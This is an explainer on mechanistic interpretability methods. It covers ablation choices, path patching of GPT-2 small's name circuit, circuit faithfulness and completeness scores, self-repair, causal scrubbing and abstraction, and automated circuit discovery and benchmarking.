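How unusual the network's state is after an intervention depends partly on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 4 when it is plural, and both are equally common. Zero ablation removes the difference between singular and plural, but also the average of 5, which later parts of the network may rely on. Mean ablation sets the activation to 5, a value the neuron never has normally. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, so the value is always 4 or 6. The combination of activations can still be new to the network, because this neuron may now indicate a plural subject while others indicate a singular one.

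*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score other models' answers, recommends zero ablation only when there is no contrasting pair of prompts. Replacing activations with averages or resampled values disrupts the network less, but the information this preserves depends on the inputs used. Wang and colleagues calculated a separate average for each sentence template, so that each position's average kept the grammatical information for that position. Resampling preserves anything the two prompts have in common, so patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden can't reveal the parts of the network that respond to both as political leaders.

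An experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-" with a number 88.1 percent of the time. The researchers replaced the activation of one head, 5.6. Taking the replacement from a run with random noise added to the input, another common method, lowered the share of numbers to 82.5 percent. Taking it from a prompt with a different number left the share at 88.0 percent. The researchers suspect that the head helps to recognise that there is a number before the hyphen, which stays true when one number replaces another. Both measurements may be correct, but only the one using noise shows that this head matters. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) therefore treat an ablation as evidence about the chosen replacement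 and the tested prompts, not as proof that a behaviour has a unique location.

### How path patching uncovered the name circuit

Wang and colleagues invented path patching to find the name circuit, and this is still its best-known use. In their main example, Mary and John go to the store, and the model has to supply "Mary" after the words "John gave a drink to". They measured the logit for Mary minus the logit for John, which averages 3.56 over sentences of this kind. For the altered prompt, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones.

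To test the path from one head (the sender) to another (the receiver), they ran the model four times. In the first two runs, they saved the model's activations on the original and altered prompts. In the third, they replaced the sender's output with its output on the altered prompt and froze all other heads at their original outputs, but let the model recompute the MLPs. They saved the resulting input to the receiver, which is what it would get if only the sender had changed. In the fourth run, they gave the receiver this input and let the model recompute everything after it. The paths they call "direct" can therefore go through MLPs but not through other heads.

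They worked backwards from the output. The table labels each head by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

| Class | Heads | Role | Receiver in the patching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to into the output | Logits |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | Logits |
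| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from John | Queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that John occurred before | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same thing by another route | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first John | Keys of the induction heads |
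| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Replace the name movers after a knockout | Logits, with the name movers knocked out |

Wang and colleagues identified the name movers first because these heads have the largest positive effect on the logits. To check that they copy names, the researchers simulated what each head would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

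The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to Mary. A head's attention depends on its query, so they looked for earlier heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here John), which attend mainly to the second John. They then patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, which revealed two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' keys also revealed three weaker heads of the same two kinds. Finally, they found the previous token heads by patching the paths into the induction heads' keys.

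Wang and colleagues then tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. They patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that kept the positions of the names but used random names, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they used sentences in which the first two names had swapped places, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred John. Reversing both the name and the position gave −3.16. The heads therefore carry information about both which name occurred twice and where it first occurred, and the position matters more.

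Surprisingly, knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, although patching their paths to the logits had reduced it a lot. Path patching had frozen the other heads, so they couldn't compensate, while the knockout let later heads respond. Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching after the knockout and identified eight backup name movers, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the original name movers.

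The circuit's 26 heads, out of 144 in the model, preserve 87 percent of the logit difference when mean ablation removes the rest. Wang and colleagues didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second John, or what the MLPs contribute. According to studies that Sun and Toneva cite, GPT-2 medium uses the same circuit, but the Pythia models use a different one.

### Why the effects of paths need not add up

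In the network with layers f and g, changing x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ one at a time lowers y by 3, 1, 3 and 1, which adds up to 8. Changing all four at once lowers y by only 7. The paths from x₁ and x₂ both go through g, and changing x₁ alone brings g to 0, so changing x₂ as well has no further effect on g.

Removing inputs one at a time from the two earlier ReLU formulas gave shares that added up to 2 or 0 instead of 1. With patching, the result also depends on whether clean values are put into the altered run or altered values into the clean run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a network in which A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The clean input is 1 and the altered input is 0. The table shows how much each intervention changes the output of this network and of one that outputs 1 only if both A and B are 1.

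| Intervention | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise the path through A | 0 | 1 |
| Noise the path through B | 0 | 1 |
| Noise both | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise the path through A | 1 | 0 |
| Denoise the path through B | 1 | 0 |
| Denoise both | 1 | 1 |

Noising one path at a time misses both paths in the OR network, and denoising one at a time misses both in the AND network.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the interaction between a part and the rest of the network as the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It is −1 for each path in the OR network and +1 for each path in the AND network. In the name circuit, they found a negative interaction for name mover 9.9 and a positive one for S-inhibition head 8.6. Noising also misses the backup name movers because of negative interactions. Denoising instead misses heads that matter only when others are working too, so it gives the duplicate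 token and previous token heads scores near zero. Replacing more heads can even do less harm. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their values on the three-name prompt lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the outputs of the 26 circuit heads lowered it further.

One remedy is to measure a path's effect under every combination of changes to the others. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) points out that this takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ measurements for each of k paths. In the OR network, noising the path through A has an effect of 0 if the path through B is intact and 1 if it isn't, for an average of 0.5. The average for B is also 0.5, so the two add up to the correct total of 1. These averages, which are weighted if there are more than two paths, are called Shapley values and always add up to the total. But for 26 paths,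 each average would require about 34 million measurements.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) deals with backups using less compute, by holding some of the other parts at their original values while patching. A backup head that is held fixed can't compensate, so the effect of the name mover becomes visible. We rarely know in advance which parts to hold, so the method averages over different sets of them.

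Sometimes the interaction is small enough to ignore. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured the effect of replacing a name mover's output in GPT-2 small, first with an S-inhibition head intact and then with that head changed. In the median run, the two effects differed by 2.62 percent of the effect's typical size, and a repeat with 24 new prompts also found small differences. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. Their test also sets the name mover's output by hand, so it leaves out the S-inhibition head's main influence, which is on where the name mover attends.

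## Scoring a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The effects of separate paths may not add up, so measuring them one at a time can't show whether the circuit they form is right. Researchers also test the circuit as a whole by ablating the rest of the network and checking how well the network still does the task. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit and applied them to their name circuit.

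### The three criteria

Let M be the whole model and C a circuit inside it. F(M) is the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name when the model runs normally. F(C) is the same average when mean ablation removes everything outside C. For a set of parts K, M \ K is the model without K, and C \ K is the circuit without K.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to do about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

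|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap for the name circuit is 0.46, which is 13 percent of F(M) (3.56). The circuit therefore keeps 87 percent of the logit difference, as mentioned earlier.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of what the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and succeeds if either of them works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that omits C₂ is wrong about the model. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. This gap should be small for every set K of parts of C:

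|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Choosing K = C₁ reveals the omission, because removing C₁ leaves the circuit empty while the model still has C₂. If K is empty, the formula reduces to faithfulness.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. Removing any of ten random sets, or any one class of heads, gave a small gap. They then built sets one node at a time, choosing each node to widen the gap. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is far from complete. These sets contained heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what most of them had in common. Later researchers turned this search for the most damaging removals into a separate test.

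Minimality requires every part to be needed. Simply removing a part v and looking for damage doesn't work, because if a circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, either can lose a part without any effect on the output. Wang and colleagues therefore ask whether there is some set K of other parts whose removal makes v matter. For each v, at least one K should make this large:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

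For a part of C₁, the right choice is K = C₂. For each head in the name circuit, there was some K for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value. Minimality is a much easier test to pass than completeness, because the researchers can pick a favourable K for each head, whereas a single bad K shows that a circuit is incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers and some of the weaker heads. I count 13 heads in the classes they list for it.

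Its faithfulness gap is only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, yet knocking out whole classes of heads easily shows that it is incomplete. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses. Under the greedy search for K, the two circuits did about equally badly.

### How the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the name circuit with faithfulness as a percentage:

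100 × F(C) / F(M)

The score can exceed 100 percent because some parts of a model work against the right answer. Suppose the parts that favour the right name contribute 5 to the logit difference and the parts that oppose it contribute −1.44, for a total of 3.56. A circuit with only the favourable parts scores 5 / 3.56, or 140 percent. It does better than the model at the task, but it describes the model less accurately than a circuit that includes both groups and scores 100 percent.

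Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same methods. They then tested the name circuit in different ways without changing the circuit itself.

| Change to the test | Effect on the name circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole nodes | Much higher |
| Use values from other prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
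| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences in which the repeated name comes first, not second | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating nodes gave lower scores than ablating edges, even though keeping a node also keeps connections that the circuit may not include, which can inflate a score. Miller and colleagues ran the test that best matches the original claim, ablating edges and taking token positions into account, and the median score was well over 100 percent. Had Wang and colleagues seen this result, they might have trusted the circuit less or chosen different edges.

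The last row of the table comes from a problem with averages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100 percent, although it is wrong about both prompts. Its scores on the separate prompts are 75 and 300 percent, which average 187.5 percent. The name circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this extreme when the model barely prefers the right name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

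Other circuits are just as sensitive. One is a circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy was dramatically higher with mean ablation than with resampling, which brought it down to 0 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent. The resampled values always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they brought in evidence for a wrong answer. (The circuit's discoverers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not every part it needs, so this doesn't refute them.)

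The choice of ablation partly determines what task a circuit has to do, so two ablations can correctly give different circuits. Miller and colleagues studied this in a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler instead of training, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Similarly, zero ablation would add to the name circuit whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation preserves that, so the circuit doesn't need it.

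This makes published scores hard to compare. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that changing the ablation can even reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Their CircuitKIT software therefore reports several checks instead of a single score.

### When later parts compensate

Ablation can also understate what a part does because later parts compensate for its absence. This is called self-repair, and the backup name movers are an example. Wang and colleagues suspected that these backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

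McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output and rerun the later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement also deprives later layers of information.

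Later layers partly made up for the loss in two ways. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before. For example, replacing attention layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer was no longer raising it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variation in how much the rest of the model compensated.

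Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the actual change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair across several model families, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

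Perhaps 30 percent of the effect comes from rescaling rather than backup. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the amplification is 2 percent. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so removing the head lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Even a head in the last layer, with no later head or MLP to replace it, can seem unimportant for this reason.

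Some of the compensation may come from corrections that layers make all the time. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), the similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction. If a layer adds 1 to a logit and the next normally subtracts 0.3 in response, then removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.7, even if no backup component takes over. But GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between layers, so the pattern can't explain its backup name movers. Patrawala and colleagues also warn that extreme changes may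 set off a separate self-repair mechanism.

Self-repair leaves some doubt about what a circuit should include. The backup heads contribute little to the output when the model runs normally. But when the heads they back up are knocked out, a circuit without them behaves differently from the model, so omitting them makes the circuit less complete. Someone who only wants to know how the model produced a particular output could still reasonably leave them out.

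### Statistical tests

A score of 87 percent doesn't come with a standard for how good it is. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with statistical tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half the inputs. The researchers allowed anything from 40 to 60 percent.
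- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit. Each real edge had to matter more than 90 percent of these.

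They tested two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. The greater-than circuit helps GPT-2 small complete a range of years with a later year. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
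| Compiled: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller models. About 20 percent of the edges in the name circuit and 50 percent of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without reducing faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the earlier result on minimality. Wang and colleagues tested heads, and could remove other heads first so that removing the tested one had an effect, while Shi and colleagues tested edges with the rest of the circuit in place. A backup edge can therefore fail Shi's test even if it would pass one like Wang's.

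The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does better than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that is very slightly worse than the model on every input therefore fails, while one that is far better on half the inputs and far worse on the other half passes. Shi and colleagues also didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real fault, so a pass is weaker evidence than it looks.

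They added easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The name and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. Knocking out any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than knocking out random edges from the rest of the model. So these circuits do contain important parts of the model, even if they aren't the self-contained mechanisms that the word "circuit" implies.

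### Testing what the parts compute

A circuit could pass all of these tests without anyone knowing what its parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to test an explanation of what the parts do. You write the explanation as a second graph, whose nodes each compute something a person can understand, and match each node to a part of the network. Causal scrubbing then swaps all the activations that the explanation implies are interchangeable and checks whether the network still performs as well.

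In their example, a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and a fourth part, C, doesn't matter. In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 both times, so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. The same is true of D's activation, because the answer to both is "true". B's activations aren't interchangeable, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C's activation can come from any input.

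The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that matters, it picks a random input on which the explanation gives that part the same value, then repeats the process for the parts that feed into it. Parts that supposedly don't matter get values from random inputs. A single run of the network may therefore combine activations from dozens of inputs. This mixing will usually destroy anything the network relies on that the explanation leaves out.

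Chan and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. They had worked out that two heads check whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket. A third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. They scored explanations on a scale where 100 percent is the network's normal loss and 0 percent is its loss with shuffled labels. Adding details of how the first two heads work gave a score of 88 percent, adding details of the third head instead gave 84 percent, and adding both gave 72 percent. More specific explanations have more chances to fail because they permit more swaps. For induction heads in a two-layer model, a simple explanation scored 35 percent and a more complicated one scored 86 percent. Path patching later showed a similar gap.

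A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is right. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a part detects. Leaving out parts that make the right answer less likely can also raise the score, as it does with faithfulness. The method can only swap activations between inputs that share exactly the same value, and the data may not contain such inputs.

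One author later described the main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which helped persuade the group to give up such research. The author thought few others adopted the method because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that it had worked fairly well on very small models, where an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held up.

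### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that shouldn't affect performance. Causal abstraction also makes swaps that should change the output, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Geiger and colleagues developed this theory for neural networks from earlier work by Beckers and Halpern.

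Suppose a network receives four shapes and should answer "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. One algorithm for this computes P (whether the first pair matches) and Q (whether the second does), and answers "yes" if P and Q are equal. For two circles and two stars, P and Q are both true, so the answer is "yes". If we replace P with its value for an input that starts with a circle and a square, P becomes false and the answer becomes "no". If some set of neurons holds P, copying their activations from the network's run on that second input into its run on the first should also change the network's answer to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

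In the strictest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons, and no two sets overlap. This is too strict if networks spread information over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow an invertible alignment map φ, which converts a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. You apply φ, swap the coordinates that hold P, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. Researchers usually restrict φ to linear maps and train it to maximize the accuracy, so they don't have to guess where each variable is.

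The definition doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction of this kind, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that the layers after the map can still produce every possible output. Under the first assumption, a sufficiently powerful φ can work out the input from the activations, compute P and Q itself, and store them in its coordinates. After a swap, φ⁻¹ only has to choose activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The accuracy is perfect, but φ has done the computation that we wanted to find in the network.

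This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on untrained Pythia language models, whose weights were random, and reached 100 percent accuracy on the name task. They also matched the name algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. In the original experiments by Geiger and colleagues, the first layer was easier to match than the others. When Sutter and colleagues repeated those experiments with powerful enough maps, the differences between layers disappeared.

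The objection doesn't apply to ordinary faithfulness scores, because ablating a fixed set of heads involves no trained map. Causal scrubbing doesn't train one either, but it lets researchers rewrite the network's graph in any form that computes the same function, and such a rewrite could hide a similar problem.

Sutter and colleagues agree that restricting φ to linear maps avoids the problem, but the result then depends on the assumption that the network stores the relevant information linearly. There is growing evidence that networks store some of it in other ways, so a linear map could miss a variable that the network does represent. A more flexible map could find a variable that isn't there, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between the two kinds of map. They did find that the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as the Pythia models trained, so the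 complexity of the map seems to reflect something the network has learned. An accuracy figure is therefore more informative if researchers also report how well the same kind of map does on an untrained network.

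## Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit through repeated path patching, and had to decide at each step what to patch next. Nobody can do this for every behaviour, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

Searching for circuits is hard partly because there are so many candidates. Each edge is either in the circuit or not, so a graph with n edges has 2ⁿ subgraphs. GPT-2 small, drawn with one node each for the input, the output, every head and every MLP, has 11,611 edges and therefore about 10³⁴⁹⁵ subgraphs. Even with a perfect test of whether a subgraph explains the behaviour, we could test only a tiny fraction of them.

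### Which searches are intractable

A search can be easy even when there are a huge number of candidates. Navigation software, for example, finds the shortest route between two cities without trying every route. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* whether circuit search has a similar shortcut. They studied networks made only of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a separate part.

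It is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one given input. No known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is probably harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. You can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but checking it on all inputs may be infeasible.

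Most attempts to make the problem easier fail too. Finding the smallest circuit is still hard in shallow networks, and so is finding a circuit that is only close to the smallest. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons whose ablation or patching changes the output.

Adolfi and colleagues did identify an easier problem, which is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, one that works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. Their method puts the neurons in any order and removes the first half. If the network still gives the right output, some later removal must break it, because removing every neuron does. Otherwise, the break is in the first half. Repeatedly halving the range finds the critical neuron among a million in about 20 tests. The circuit may still contain any number of useless neurons.

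These results describe the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

### Removing one edge at a time

The best-known automated method is ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. You give it pairs of clean and altered prompts, a measure of how much the output changes, and a threshold τ. It then works backwards through the graph:

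1. Start with the whole graph and take the edges in order, from the output towards the input.
2. Replace the value that the next edge carries with its value on the altered prompt.
3. If the output changes by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Continue until you have tested every edge. The edges that remain form the circuit.

For GPT-2 small, this takes 11,611 tests instead of 2¹¹⁶¹¹. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and no value is obviously correct. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Conmy and colleagues themselves noted that the results are sensitive to the threshold and the measure of change.

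Testing edges one at a time can also leave useless parts in the circuit. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan give the example of a network that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

with a separate part for each term. If x = 1, the output is 1. Setting the first term to zero changes the output to 0, setting the second to zero changes it to 2, and setting the third to zero changes it to 0. The search therefore keeps all three parts, although the third would be enough by itself. The opposite happens if two paths can each do the whole job. The search drops whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so the circuit depends on the order of the edges.

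### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids running the model separately for each edge by using gradients. The input to a part v is a sum of what earlier parts wrote, so patching the edge from u to v changes that input by x′ᵤ − xᵤ, where xᵤ is u's output on the clean prompt and x′ᵤ its output on the altered one. The gradient ∂L/∂xᵥ measures how quickly a score L, such as the logit difference, changes with v's input. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how much patching the edge would lower the score:

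s(u → v) = (xᵤ − x′ᵤ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂xᵥ

Scoring all the edges takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass. You then keep the edges with the highest scores.

The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly the same between the two prompts. Suppose v outputs min(z, 1), this output is the score, and the edge carries all of z. On the clean prompt z is 3, and on the altered prompt it is 0. Patching the edge lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But v is saturated at z = 3, meaning that small changes in z have no effect, so the gradient is 0. EAP calculates 3 × 0 = 0 and discards an edge that the whole output depends on. EAP can also overestimate the size of an effect. If z is 0.5 on the clean prompt and 3 on the altered one, it estimates an effect of −2.5, when the true effect is −0.5. Attention can saturate similarly when a head already gives nearly all its attention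 to one token.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the gradient over m points between the altered and clean values:

s(u → v) = (xᵤ − x′ᵤ)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂xᵥ, with the gradient taken at x′ᵥ + (k/m)(xᵥ − x′ᵥ)

In the saturated example, five steps put z at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. With 100 steps, the score is 0.99. One version of the method moves the model's input gradually from the altered prompt to the clean one, which takes one run per step. Another moves the activations of each layer separately, which takes one run per step for every layer.

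Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in CircuitKIT because it is fast and gives stable circuits when they resample the data. But even a perfect estimate would only measure the effect of patching each edge alone, and the effect of patching several edges together may not equal the sum of their individual effects.

### Learning a mask

A third group of methods considers many edges at once. Each edge gets a mask α between 0 and 1, and carries a mixture of its clean and altered values:

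αx + (1 − α)x′

Training adjusts all the masks together while keeping the model's weights fixed. It minimizes the difference between the masked model's output and the full model's, plus a penalty λ Σα for leaving edges open. Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 at the end gives a circuit.

Rounding can go wrong in the network with three terms. Suppose its altered input is 0. If all the masks start at 1, training lowers the subtracted term's mask to 0 and the other two masks to about 0.5, because those two terms together only have to supply x. Rounding both masks up doubles the output, and rounding both down gives 0. To avoid this, many methods, including Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024), draw the masks from a distribution that often produces exactly 0 or 1.

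Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out that this kind of training is often unstable, needs careful tuning, and has to start again for each circuit size. Their own method gives every edge a score sᵢ and picks a random budget k at each training step. The masks are

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where σ is the sigmoid function and c is whatever number makes the masks add up to k. Edges with higher scores are always more open, so one training run ranks all the edges and provides circuits of every size. The researchers also proved that after a single step of a simple form of training, the scores are on average a version of integrated gradients. The remaining steps can be seen as correcting that first estimate.

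*IBCircuit* (2026) describes a way to learn masks without altered prompts, by limiting how much information can pass through the masked parts. The method recovered the name circuit in GPT-2 small better than ACDC did, but it recovered the greater-than circuit less well. This comparison uses circuits that researchers found by hand as the right answer, and both of those circuits failed all three of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests.

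DiscoGP, another method that learns masks, looks for parts of the network that its developers call sheaves. A sheaf has to perform the task with everything else in the model set to zero, so it can't rely on average activations or those from another prompt. This is a demanding test of whether part of the network can do the task, but the full network might do it in another way.

Researchers had already met this problem in image networks. They looked for critical pathways, the smallest groups of neurons that keep a network's response to an image the same after pruning. Khakzar and colleagues (2021) found that paths chosen this way need not carry the information the network used. A small example shows how this can happen:

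a = ReLU(x₁)
d = ReLU(a)
c = ReLU(x₂ − a)
y = d + c

If both inputs are 2, then a and d are 2, c is 0, and the output is 2, all of it coming from x₁ through a and d. But if we set a and d to zero, c becomes ReLU(2 − 0) = 2, and the output is still 2. The smallest group of neurons that preserves the output is therefore c alone, even though c was inactive in the full network and receives x₂. Khakzar and colleagues proposed instead choosing neurons by how much they contribute to the intact network's response.

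### Comparing the methods

Until recently, most papers tested new methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark so that researchers could compare methods on the same terms. It covers the name task, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, with four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges upwards. For a circuit C in a model N, the benchmark calculates

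f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every part patched. A circuit that does as well as the model scores 1, and a useless one scores 0. If Cₖ is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, the two summary scores are

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that perform well, even if they do better than the model. CMD (circuit–model distance) penalises any difference from the model, so 0 is ideal. CMD is the better measure of the two if the aim is to explain how the model produced its output.

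The table gives some of the CMD results. The last column comes from a small model trained to use a known circuit. It shows how often an edge in the real circuit scores higher than an edge outside it, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
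| Patching each edge exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

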